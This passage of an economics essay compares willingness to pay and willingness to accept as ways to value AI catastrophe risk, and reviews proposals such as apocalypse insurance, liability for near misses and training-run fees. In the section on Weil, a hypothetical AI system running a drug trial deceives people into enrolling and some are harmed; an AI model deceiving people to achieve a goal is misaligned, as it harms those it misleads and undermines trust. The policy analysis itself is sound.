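Shogren's lunches are also a poor model of a serious danger. About 1 in 1,000 people who catch salmonella die, so the ordinary lunch carried a 1 in 137 million risk of death. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk is worth 7 cents. Sellers also gave little weight to the odds, asking almost as much money to face Clostridium as to face Campylobacter, although Clostridium was about 200 times rarer.

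### Why the gap looks too large for standard theory

Hanemann's theory may predict where the gap appears without explaining its size. The income test that Horowitz and McConnell took from Sugden gives similar results for safer food and for mugs. In the last rounds of the salmonella experiment, buyers offered 56 cents and sellers asked for $1.23. A lack of substitutes could explain that gap only if each extra dollar of income raised a buyer's bid for the safer lunch by 54 cents.

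Horowitz and McConnell applied this test to the average ratios in their collection:

| Type of good | Increase in WTP that the gap implies for each extra dollar of income |
|---|---|
| Public goods | 90 cents |
| Health and safety | 90 cents |
| Ordinary private goods | 66 cents |
| Lotteries | 52 cents |

These figures can't all describe the same person. Horowitz and McConnell point out that the amounts a person puts towards all goods from each extra dollar have to add up to one dollar, so someone who put 90 cents towards cleaner air would have 10 cents left for everything else, including safety.

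Some of the studies also measured directly how WTP varies with income. In Brookshire and Coursey's study, WTP for a public good rose by about 0.3 cents with each extra dollar of income, whereas the gaps implied increases of 59 to 99 cents. Errors in reported income could make the measured effect too small, but hardly by a factor of 200.

Horowitz and McConnell draw no final conclusion about the cause. People's preferences may differ from the standard theory, as loss aversion suggests, or their answers may not reflect their preferences at all. Or they may answer WTP questions sensibly but WTA questions badly.

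### Misunderstood procedures

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, tested whether the gap arises because people misunderstand what experimenters ask them to do. Someone used to haggling may name a high selling price out of habit, even when the rules make honesty the best strategy. When they used procedures designed to prevent such mistakes, they found no significant gap for mugs.

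Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) confirmed the result for mugs but found a persistent gap for lotteries under the same procedures. Plott and Zeiler's own unpublished lottery data had also shown a gap. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that they had been asking about goods such as mugs and candy bars, and that an experimenter can make the gap for those goods appear or disappear by changing the procedure.

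Even the result for mugs is uncertain. *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) reports a failed attempt to replicate it. Misunderstanding probably explains part of the gap in some experiments, but nobody has shown that it explains the gap for risks.

*Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to surveys. Quebecers answered a single yes-or-no question about protecting vast wetlands in the north of the province, framed as an advisory referendum with compulsory payment. One group considered paying, and another considered receiving compensation. Everyone also said how much they thought the survey would influence the government.

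Among people who saw at least a moderate chance that the survey would matter, WTA was only 1.0 to 1.2 times WTP. Among those who thought it unlikely to matter, the share who accepted compensation hardly changed over a wide range of sums, which led to an implausibly large estimate of WTA.

This is the best evidence that a large gap is not inevitable for a public good. It also agrees with standard theory, which predicts a small gap when the sums are small compared with income. But Vossler and colleagues did not assign people's beliefs about the survey at random. People who expect the government to listen may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect what they would accept.

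### What people say about risks of death

In 1980, Thaler reported asking people how much they would pay to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of sudden death, and how much they would want to be paid to accept the same risk. Kahneman and colleagues write that the second amount was "higher by one or two orders of magnitude", or about 10 to 100 times as large.

Neither of the main theories predicts a gap this large. With Jones's utility function and a life worth 180 years of consumption, a person who had to pay or be paid within one year would pay 15% of that year's consumption to remove the risk and want 22% to accept it, a ratio of 1.4. Loss aversion alone predicts a ratio of 2, or 4 if paying also feels like a loss. Thaler's question was hypothetical, and people may have been refusing to sell their safety instead of naming a price for it. Kahneman and colleagues similarly suggest that people may demand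 huge sums for public goods because they find the transaction illegitimate.

The health and safety studies in Horowitz and McConnell's review have an average ratio of 10, but this leaves out many of the people who objected most. Some researchers drop the answers of anyone who would not accept the trade under any condition. Horowitz and McConnell kept two safety studies that did this, so the measured WTA in those studies is too low. They excluded a third, a national survey on the value of safety by Jones-Lee, Hammerton and Philips, because 81% of respondents said they would never accept. Some of these refusals may express protected values, but an average of the remaining 19% would poorly represent the public.

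The way researchers ask the questions could raise or lower the ratio. In New Zealand, Guria and colleagues (2005) asked the same people both questions and used iterative bidding, in which the interviewer changes the sum in steps until the person changes their answer. Respondents can then adjust one answer to fit the other, and may treat the changing sums as a negotiation.

Most surveys in this field share at least one of these weaknesses. Vossler and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that compare WTP and WTA, and 62% of them only compared answers from the same people. Sixteen of the studies concern health and safety, and people could avoid the payment in 15 of them, for instance by not buying a product. This differs from a safety tax that everyone must pay or a risk that everyone must bear.

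### Workers who change jobs

Wage data avoid the problem of hypothetical answers. Workers who move to more dangerous jobs accept extra risk in return for money, while those who move to safer jobs give up money to reduce their risk. If losing safety weighs twice as much as gaining it, the pay rise for taking on an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death should be about twice the pay cut for avoiding the same risk.

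Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014) studied American workers who changed jobs and found no significant difference between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. Viscusi (2015), in *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment*, concludes that the reference state has no significant effect on labour-market estimates of the value of a statistical life. This supports US agencies' practice of using wage premiums to measure willingness to pay.

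The finding is much weaker evidence about risks that people have not chosen, because workers who change jobs face a market rate for danger. If employers pay $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk, a worker who would want $3,000 turns down the dangerous job and so isn't counted among those who moved to one. The others move at roughly the market rate, whether their new job is more dangerous or less.

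Similarly, each round of the mug markets had a single price for buyers and sellers, so completed trades alone would have shown no gap. The gap showed up in the mugs that owners kept. Equal wage changes among workers who moved are therefore compatible with a large gap among workers who stayed.

Job risks are also small, and a worker who regrets accepting one can quit. For a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, standard theory predicts almost no gap. An AI catastrophe could carry a risk a hundred times larger, and people could not escape it by changing jobs or moving to another country. There is also no going rate to bring the amounts they demand closer together.

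Viscusi adds that people can have a reference state for money as well as for risk. A policy may change both, which gives four possible measures of value instead of the usual two. In experiments on water quality, the reference state for cost had a particularly strong effect. If that holds for AI, some people would offer to pay little for safety because a new tax feels like a loss, even if they care a lot about the risk.

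### What the ratios imply for AI

The experiments cover small risks and small sums, but their ratios can take the place of the factor of two for loss aversion in the earlier estimate of what people would accept for a 1% risk from AI. WTP stays at 10.7% of yearly consumption with Jones's utility function, but WTA changes a great deal:

| Ratio for small risks | Evidence | WTA for a 1% risk, Jones's utility | WTA for a 1% risk, logarithmic utility | Risk at which no sum is enough, Jones's utility |
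|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Job changes | 13.6% | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| 1.2 | Quebec wetlands, highest estimate | 17% | 15% | 6.9% |
| 2.0 | Loss aversion | 32% | 27% | 4.2% |
| 3.3 | Tunçel and Hammitt, all goods | 66% | 49% | 2.5% |
| 10 | Horowitz and McConnell, health and safety | no sum is enough | 232% | 0.8% |

A ratio of 10 between willingness to accept and willingness to pay is hard to trust, because it comes largely from surveys that record people's first answers, and a few extreme demands can greatly raise an ordinary mean. The ratio of 1.0 comes from people who chose their risks at a market price. For a risk imposed on everyone, a ratio between 1.2 and 3.3 seems more plausible, though no experiment has tested a risk as large as 1% or one that people could not escape.

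Even in that range, the default entitlement matters far more at Jones's baseline than standard theory suggests. A person with $56,000 to consume would pay about $6,000 a year to stop a project with a 1% risk. Under standard theory they would want at least $7,600 to allow it, but with a ratio of 1.2 to 3.3 they would want between $9,400 and $37,000. At the upper end, a project worth $30,000 a year to its developers and customers for each person exposed would go ahead if the public had to pay to stop it, but not if the developers had to pay for permission.

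## Who is entitled to safety from AI, and who must pay whom?

Risks from AI do not meet the conditions for economists' well-known argument that, if people could bargain freely, who holds the right to safety would affect only who pays, not whether a risky project goes ahead.

### Cattle and crops

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a farmer whose neighbour's cattle stray into the crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer adds $3 of damage.

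Suppose the third steer earns its owner $2 a year. If the owner must pay for damage, he keeps only two steers, because the third would cost him $3 in damages. If he owes nothing, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give up the third steer, and both are better off. If the third steer earns $5, the owner keeps it under either rule, because $3 is the most he would owe or the farmer would offer. In both examples, the law determines who pays but doesn't change the size of the herd.

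Coase also objected to describing such disputes as one person harming another. Protecting the farmer harms the cattle owner, so somebody loses either way. Stopping an AI project might likewise delay a cure for a disease. This is a good reason to count what people lose when a project stops, but it doesn't settle who should hold the right.

Later economists turned the example into the "Coase theorem". Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that free bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. The second is that it leads to the same outcome whoever starts with the right. The second claim needs stronger assumptions. Moving money from one side to the other must not change how much safety the two sides would agree on, and everyone must be able to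 pay what the right is worth to them.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and argued that the initial right does affect the outcome once bargaining is expensive.

### Why the bargain fails for AI

The farmer has one neighbour, but a risk of extinction affects more than 8 billion people. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, show how involving many people can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In their example, a town would pay $10 million for a park on land that its 1,000 owners value at $8 million. The sale can fail because some owners hold out for more, or because some townspeople pretend not to want the park and leave others to pay.

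Both problems would be severe for AI. Suppose developers need everyone's consent to a 1% risk and could afford to pay each of 340 million Americans $10,000 a year, while each would accept $7,600. The deal would create a surplus of about $800 billion a year, and the last person to sign could demand most of it. Suppose instead that the public has to pay, and that the developers would stop for $1 trillion a year. That is about $2,900 per American, less than half what each would be willing to pay. But one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so everyone has a reason to let others pay.

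A rule that makes the public pay for safety also encourages threats. Coase noticed that a cattle owner might enlarge his herd just to be paid to reduce it, and regarded this as a temporary manoeuvre before a deal. With AI, the threats could continue indefinitely, because the public would have to buy out each new company that started a dangerous project.

Bargainers also need to know a lot about each other. A developer knows more than the public about how dangerous its system is, and only the people exposed know how little they would accept. According to Medema, such private information is "deadly for the Coase theorem". McKelvey and Page, whose work Medema reviews, find that it biases the outcome towards whoever holds the right, with too much pollution when polluters hold it and too little when their victims do. The default entitlement could therefore matter for AI even if willingness to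 pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) were equal.

People may disagree about the risk even when nobody is hiding anything. By the earlier calculation, a person who puts the risk at 5% would want $84,000 a year to accept it, while a developer who puts it at 0.1% would consider $680 more than enough.

Medema reports that Coase later dismissed the effect of payments on people's wealth as normally too small to matter. This is reasonable for $3 worth of crops, but not for $84,000, which is one and a half times what the average American consumes in a year. Some legal scholars have argued that courts should give a disputed right to whoever would end up with it after free bargaining. Hoffman and Spitzer, in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept*, point out that there may be no such person, because whoever gets the right first will keep it if its value to a polluter lies between a neighbour's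 WTP and WTA.

Finally, a bargain needs someone to enforce it. The farmer can sue after the cattle trample the crops, but no one could enforce a bargain over AI risk after extinction.

### Consent, damages or a ban

Once the state has decided who holds a right, it must decide how to protect that right. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder agrees to. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it if they pay a sum set by the state, as when a government buys land for a road against the owner's wishes. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it at all.

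The table shows what the first two rules would cost for a risk from AI, using the earlier figures for a person who consumes $56,000 a year. Payments last ten years. Expected harm is the risk multiplied by the value of the person's remaining life at the time of the catastrophe.

| Rule | Measure | 1% risk, per person a year | 5% risk, per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has the right, and the public must buy it | WTP | up to $6,000 | up to $21,000 |
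| The public has the right, and the developer owes damages | Expected harm | $6,700 | $33,600 |
| The public has the right, and the developer needs consent | WTA | at least $7,600 | at least $84,000 |

Under standard theory, the choice between requiring damages and requiring consent looks unimportant at a 1% risk, but at 5% it can decide the outcome. At that risk, the gains from a project worth $50,000 a year per person could cover the damages but not the amount people would have to be paid to consent.

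**Consent.** If everyone had to consent, a developer imposing a 1% risk would have to pay Americans about $2.6 trillion a year, and a single refusal would stop the project. Calabresi and Melamed explain that the law doesn't require this consent for ordinary accident risks because drivers can't negotiate with everyone they might injure. A legislature could consent on the public's behalf, so holdouts couldn't stop the project, but each person would then have only a vote instead of a veto. Offering money might lose votes, as it reduced support in the Swiss village that was asked to take nuclear waste.

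**Damages.** Under this rule the developer can go ahead but must compensate anyone it harms. At $10 million per life, extinction would leave it owing $3.4 quadrillion for Americans alone, or about 110 years of US GDP, and nobody would be alive to pay or collect. The state would therefore have to charge the developer for the risk beforehand, or after smaller accidents. People who wanted more than the official sum could not get it. Calabresi and Melamed accept this drawback in the case of land, where an owner may value a house above its market price.

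**A ban on selling.** Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons to forbid the sale of an entitlement, and two of them apply to AI. First, a sale may harm people who took no part in it. If every American agreed to a 1% risk of extinction, the rest of the world and everyone who would have lived later would bear that risk too. Second, setting a price is wasted effort when it would be too high for anyone to pay. This reason is weaker at a 1% risk, where some project might be worth the price, than at a 10% risk, where no payment would suffice in Jones's model.

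### The argument for paying people in advance

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that AI developers should have to buy "apocalypse insurance". The argument starts from libertarian principles about property and free exchange, and has five steps:

1. People should pay for the harm they do to others. If a factory fills a neighbour's air with lead dust, its owner owes the neighbour for the damage.
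2. Exposing others to a harm you couldn't pay for is a kind of theft. You keep the gains if all goes well, and they bear the loss if it doesn't.
3. The usual remedy is liability insurance. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of doing ten times as much damage as they could afford, each can put a tenth of their wealth into a pool that covers the expected cost.
4. This remedy fails for extinction. An insurer would sell the cover very cheaply, knowing that it would never have to pay a claim.
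5. Developers must therefore pay in advance, directly to everyone they put at risk, and enough that each person prefers the money to the safety. A developer that can't afford this must stop.

As critics have pointed out, a payment made before the disaster is the price of permission, not insurance. Soares is therefore proposing a property rule, and the relevant measure is willingness to accept (WTA).

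The first four steps support only the weaker conclusion that developers should pay something in advance. A government could satisfy them by charging for expected harm, whether or not people agreed to the risk. To show that developers need consent, Soares must take the comparison with theft literally, since a thief who leaves the market price of a car on the driveway has still stolen it. Soares is also inconsistent about the price, which is a sum that each person would accept in one passage and premiums proportional to the risk multiplied by the value of humanity's whole future in another. The second price measures expected harm and could be far larger.

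People disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. One critic used skilled forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its economic output. Spread over 77 years, the bill came to about $100 billion a year. The critic noted that this leaves out the value of people's lives. Valuing lives instead, at the World Health Organization project's average of $3.76 million each, would raise the bill to about $1.5 trillion a year.

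Soares agreed that the proposal is underspecified, but said its purpose was to establish a principle, not to design a policy. The objection is also weaker against requiring consent than against setting an official price. If each person can refuse, each can use their own estimate of the risk, so nobody has to agree on one. However, the developer then has to satisfy even the most pessimistic person.

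**Developers could pay with promises of future wealth.** A company that planned to keep 10% of the wealth created by advanced AI could offer to keep 9% instead. The extra 1% might be worth more than any cash premium, but the offer would change nothing today and leave the danger the same. On the other hand, if developers can't pay out of future gains, the price might block a project with a tiny chance of disaster and an excellent chance of making everyone much better off.

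Soares had anticipated part of this. Developers could borrow against the value they create, but perhaps only against the part that wouldn't exist if a more careful group built the same technology a little later. A practical test would be whether lenders will advance the money, since developers could then pay people in cash now. If investors who study the company consider its promises too risky, the public arguably shouldn't have to accept them either.

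**Some people would refuse any sum.** Another critic would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million now, but would refuse any amount if they already had $50 million. Jones's utility function gives the same pattern, because richer people have more to lose and less to gain from extra money. Someone with average consumption would refuse any payment over ten years if the risk were 8.3%, while someone who consumes ten times as much would refuse at about 0.7%. Even at Jones's baseline risk of 1%, people who consume more than about $400,000 a year would refuse every offer, and each of them could block the project.

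Soares would presumably think this is the right result, since under the argument developers who can't pay must stop. But this result gives the rich a veto even if everyone else would gladly take the money. A liability rule avoids that veto by overriding some people's refusals.

**Libertarians permit many risks.** The influential libertarian Murray Rothbard held that people may use force only against threats that are "palpable, immediate, and direct". Walter Block, another libertarian, has defended flights over houses and nuclear power on similar grounds. If they are right, building AI violates nobody's rights unless the developer intends harm.

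Soares accepts the comparison with aircraft but draws the opposite conclusion, that airlines owe the people below a very small payment. That may sound absurd, but Rothbard's rule has a worse problem at high risks, because it would let someone risk everyone's lives as long as the danger was accidental and lay in the future. One reason to treat AI differently from driving is that drivers expose one another to similar risks, so most of what they owe would cancel out, whereas a few AI companies impose risk on billions of people who create no comparable risk in return.

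Soares doesn't expect any country to adopt apocalypse insurance, and instead supports a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, enforced by governments.

### Charging for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants to keep damages but collect them after accidents small enough that courts still function. Developers would be liable for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care, just as someone who keeps a tiger is liable when it bites a neighbour. If an accident could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

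In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The patients could sue for their injuries. But the deception would also show that the company had released a system that would deceive people to achieve a goal, and a more capable system of that kind might have done far more damage.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Weil explained how to calculate the extra damages. Suppose that, when the company released the system, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. Those risks equal 100 and 8,000 expected deaths, so at $10 million per death, the company should expect to pay $81 billion. Weil said the court should add more in cases where preventing a small accident would also have made a large one less likely.

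This is a liability rule, and its price is expected harm. Courts might charge less in practice. Weil told Filan that courts value lives below the figures regulators use, partly because they leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it. The money would go to the people who sued, and everyone else exposed to the risk would get nothing.

The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure against. Insurance policies now cover at most around $10 billion, though Weil has used a limit of $1 trillion. Even at $1 trillion, covering the $3.4 quadrillion for American lives would take 3,400 near misses per extinction. A system with a 1% chance of causing extinction would have to produce 34 near misses on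 average, each followed by a $1 trillion judgment. Weil concedes that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do with drugs.

US law would also have to change. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Some developers also don't believe in the larger risks, so they wouldn't expect to pay for them. Weil proposes making them buy liability insurance, since they would then have to convince an insurer that they were right.

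### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that near misses would give developers a clear enough signal. Accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to find, courts would estimate that danger inconsistently, and a company might find it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research.

Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely they are. The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own systems but have a reason to understate the risk.

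To encourage honesty, the survey would pay more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people then do best by answering truthfully, provided they expect most others to do so. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. A developer that understated the risk would then lower only its competitors' fees.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a formula that rewards projects with many backers. In the standard version, if one company gives a project $100 million, the government adds nothing. If four companies give $25 million each, the government adds $300 million. This gives developers a reason to cooperate on research that would benefit them all.

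The fee is a liability rule too. A developer may impose the risk if it pays the expected harm, and nobody can refuse. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear plants used to pay because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running a plant more carefully did not lower its fee. A fee based on computing power could have a similar flaw, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with an equally large model unless the survey distinguished between them.

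In a later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, would cover the few largest companies. Each company would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the others. (By then Trout worked for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) The scheme could work for disasters that leave survivors, but Soares's fourth step still applies to extinction, because the insurer would never pay that claim.

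### How the three prices compare

| Proposal | Whose right | When the developer pays | Who receives the money | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Each person's, with a veto | Before taking the risk | Everyone exposed | WTA |
| Weil | The public's, without a veto | After a near miss | The people who sue | Expected harm, as courts value it |
| Trout, 2024 | The public's, without a veto | Before each training run | The government, partly for safety research | Expected harm, as experts and officials estimate it |

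None of the three uses willingness to pay (WTP) directly, because none makes the public buy its own safety. WTP is still used indirectly if a court or agency calculates expected harm from the value of a statistical life.

For a 1% risk of extinction, the differences between the proposals matter less than they appear to, because any of the three rules would stop the project if fully enforced. No developer could pay the $34 trillion of expected harm to Americans alone, and the price of consent would be even higher.

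At a risk of 1 in a million, the expected harm is $3.4 billion, or $10 per American, which a large company could pay. In standard theory at least, WTP, WTA and expected harm are nearly equal for a risk this small. The choice between the proposals would then depend mostly on practical questions, such as whether courts or surveys estimate small risks better, and whether a company has to find 340 million people to pay them $10 each.

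### The default in current law

Few laws state who is entitled to safety from AI, but a default always applies. Calabresi and Melamed point out that when a state leaves victims to bear their losses, it in effect gives whoever caused those losses a right to cause them without paying.

In the United States, developers are generally allowed to impose the risk. People who are harmed can sue for negligence, but they have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would probably look at how a company tested its model and not at whether it should have built the model at all. A developer that followed standard practice might owe nothing, even if it knew the practice was inadequate.

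Recent state laws give AI developers new duties but don't change this default. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither requires developers to get the public's consent or pay people for bearing the risk. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a third of a cent per American.

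The European Union gives the public more protection. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks to society. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This power resembles a veto that officials hold for the public, but developers don't need permission first, and the fines don't compensate the people exposed. Withdrawing a model from the European market also wouldn't protect Europeans if the model could cause extinction from somewhere else.

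In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies have agreed to take more care, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. They keep the right to impose the risk and can abandon the accord without owing anyone compensation.

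Americans who want less risk than AI developers choose to impose have to help pay to reduce it, through taxes or donations, and have no legal claim to compensation for bearing the risk that remains.

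## Which measure should a cost-benefit analysis of AI risk use?

US law mostly leaves the public to bear the risk from AI, so an analyst who followed the law would value safety by willingness to pay (WTP) rather than willingness to accept (WTA). But one reason to do the analysis is to find out whether the law should change, and an analysis that assumes the current default can't help much with that. Economists usually justify cost-benefit analysis by a compensation test, which comes in two forms that can give opposite answers for AI.

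### Two tests and one project

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the compensation test in 1939. In Kaldor's form, a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers out of their gains. In Hicks's form, it passes if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up.

When a project puts the public at risk, Kaldor's form compares the gains with the public's WTA, while Hicks's form uses their WTP. For the earlier project with a 5% risk of extinction, someone who consumes $56,000 a year would pay up to $21,000 a year for ten years (37.5% of their consumption) to avoid the risk, and would want at least $84,000 a year (150%) to accept it. These figures are illustrations calculated from Jones's utility function, not Jones's own estimates.

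| Yearly gains per person exposed | Kaldor's form | Hicks's form |
|---|---|---|
| Under $21,000 | Fails | Fails |
| $21,000 to $84,000 | Fails | Passes |
| Over $84,000 | Passes | Passes |

If the project is worth $50,000 a year per person exposed, as in the earlier example, the default entitlement decides.

For 340 million Americans, the middle row runs from about $7 trillion to $29 trillion a year, or 23% to 92% of GDP. A project with gains below this range fails both forms at a 5% risk, so the choice of measure matters only for AI that would transform the economy.

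The result of Kaldor's test also depends on whether the project has already started. If it is running and the government considers stopping it, the public become the winners. They would pay $21,000 each, which is less than the $50,000 that developers and customers would lose, so stopping the project also fails the test. The test therefore favours whatever already exists, which gives an advantage to a developer who launches before anyone does the analysis.

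Economists have long known that Kaldor's test is unreliable. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can approve both a change and its reversal, as the philosopher Broome (2024) recounts in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*. Scitovsky suggested counting a change as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails, but Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that this stricter test can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Broome considers Kaldor's test thoroughly discredited and is shocked that the EPA still relies on it.

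A more basic problem is that nobody has to pay the compensation. In Broome's example, a rich man would pay a lot to have a poor man's hovel moved out of his view, and the poor man would accept the money. If the rich man has the hovel moved without paying, he gets a slightly better view and the poor man gets a worse home. An AI project that passed Kaldor's test without paying anyone would likewise benefit some people while exposing others to a risk of death.

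Robin Boadway added in 1974 that real payments would change prices, so winners who seem able to compensate the losers may not actually be able to. This hardly matters for an ordinary regulation, but $84,000 a year for every American is close to all of GDP, and people couldn't spend it at today's prices unless the economy produced far more.

### When the same people gain and lose

Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, argues that a large gap between WTP and WTA worsens an existing problem by making the two forms of the test conflict more often. Hammitt adds that when the same people receive the benefits and bear the costs, their preference for a policy can't depend on which measure they use.

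This is easy to check. Suppose a safety programme costs each person a tax t. A person with income M should support it if

u(M − t, safe) > u(M, at risk)

A person can check whether this holds by asking whether they would pay more than t for the programme. They could also imagine that they have already paid t for it and ask whether they would want more than t to give it up. The two questions are equivalent because giving up the programme means getting t back and facing the risk again. The much higher WTA of $84,000 applies to a person who has safety without having paid for it.

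An analyst who overlooks this could recommend a tax that nobody wants. Suppose removing the 5% risk would cost each person $30,000 a year. People would pay at most $21,000, so they would rather live with the risk, but an analyst who compared the cost with their WTA of $84,000 would recommend the tax. WTP is the right measure for safety that the public pays for itself, even if the public has a moral right to be safe, because that right is a reason for somebody else to pay.

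The conflict between the tests also disappears if everyone shares equally in the project's gains, so that each person receives $50,000 a year along with the 5% risk. On Jones's utility function, someone whose consumption rises to $106,000 would pay up to about $56,000 to be safe again. That is more than they gained, so they would reject the project, in agreement with the WTA test. The public's WTP was only $21,000 because the $50,000 went to other people.

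When some people gain and others lose, Hammitt thinks it is more useful to ask directly whether the benefits justify the harms than to hide that question in a technical debate about measures. AI falls somewhere between this case and one where the same people gain and lose, because developers and shareholders would die in an extinction along with everyone else but would receive a much larger share of the gains.

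### What people regard as normal

Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong (2012) argue in *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* that the measure should depend on people's reference state, the situation they regard as normal. Drivers stuck behind a spilled load probably regard a clear road as normal. Clearing the road therefore ends a loss for them, and its value is the payment they would accept to leave it blocked. Agencies would normally use what the drivers would pay to have it cleared, which treats a blocked road as normal.

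In their starkest example, an analyst values stopping a beating at the most the victim would pay to stop it. The analyst is then treating being beaten as the victim's normal state. A victim who paid that much would be no better off than if the beating had continued.

They support this with a survey in which 135 Chinese university students valued changes in the risk of having a bicycle stolen. The change was always between 5% and 15%, and the questionnaires differed in the direction of the change and in which level of risk they described as long-standing. These are the average answers, in yuan:

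| | The risk before the change is normal | The risk after the change is normal |
|---|---|---|
| The risk falls from 15% to 5% | WTP 20 | WTA 46 |
| The risk rises from 5% to 15% | WTA 42 | WTP 17 |

The direction of the change in risk made little difference to the value, while the choice between paying and accepting compensation more than doubled it. But the money was hypothetical, and each figure comes from fewer than 40 students. The questionnaire also specified which risk to regard as normal, so the survey doesn't show what people regard as normal without being told.

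Knetsch and colleagues also deny that knowing about a danger makes it part of the reference state. Drivers know that accidents happen but still regard not having one as normal. By the same reasoning, public warnings that advanced AI is coming would not make people feel they have to pay to avoid its dangers.

They conclude that the value of a statistical life should rest on willingness to accept, which makes wage premiums at least the right kind of evidence. They think surveys of what people would pay to reduce a risk almost certainly understate the value of life, which encourages activities that put people in danger.

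This is a good argument about what people lose when someone imposes a risk on them. It's weaker as a guide to public spending, where Hammitt's point applies and the people who feel the loss also pay the tax. Reference states can also change. If people came to regard a 5% risk as normal after living with it for a generation, the measured harm would fall even though the danger stayed the same.

Viscusi puts the burden of proof on analysts who want to use a measure other than WTP. They should have relevant evidence and check that it is rational for the reference state to matter. The job-change studies give no reason to depart from WTP for the small risks that agencies regulate. No survey has measured WTA for AI risk, so under a strict reading of Viscusi's rule, analysts should still use WTP.

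A wide gap between WTA and WTP is easier to defend as rational for large risks than for small ones, though. In the 5% example, WTA is four times WTP even without loss aversion, because money is a poor substitute for a life. If a developer is asking for permission to impose a risk of several per cent, an analysis that reports only WTP leaves out the extra compensation people could rationally require. It should report both figures and say who would gain and who would lose.

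### What official guidance says

The main US guidance on analysing regulations is the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Circular A-4. The 2003 edition is in force again, although OMB had replaced it with a longer one in November 2023 (OMB, 2023). The new edition was to apply to most proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2023). The Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025 (*Guidance Is Not Enough*, 2025), and Executive Order 14192 required OMB to reinstate the 2003 edition. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still argues for an update (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

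WTP is the preferred measure in the 2003 edition, though WTA is also accepted as valid. The edition describes the two as comparable when the change is small and people have reasonably close substitutes, but neither condition holds for a 5% chance of extinction. EPA's 2000 guidelines, which Knetsch and colleagues quote, give a more practical reason for using WTP, that it is "often easier to measure and estimate".

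A different document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes, so it would apply to a government budget for AI safety research. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the circular's 2023 edition and reinstated the 1992 edition.

For new regulations, the choice between WTP and WTA may now matter less. The 1993 order that requires cost-benefit analysis still stands, but Executive Order 14192 also makes agencies repeal ten rules for every new one and more than offset the new rule's costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* says this effectively replaces weighing benefits against costs. The offset requirement counts only costs, so an AI safety rule worth $84,000 to each person is no easier to issue under it than one worth $21,000.

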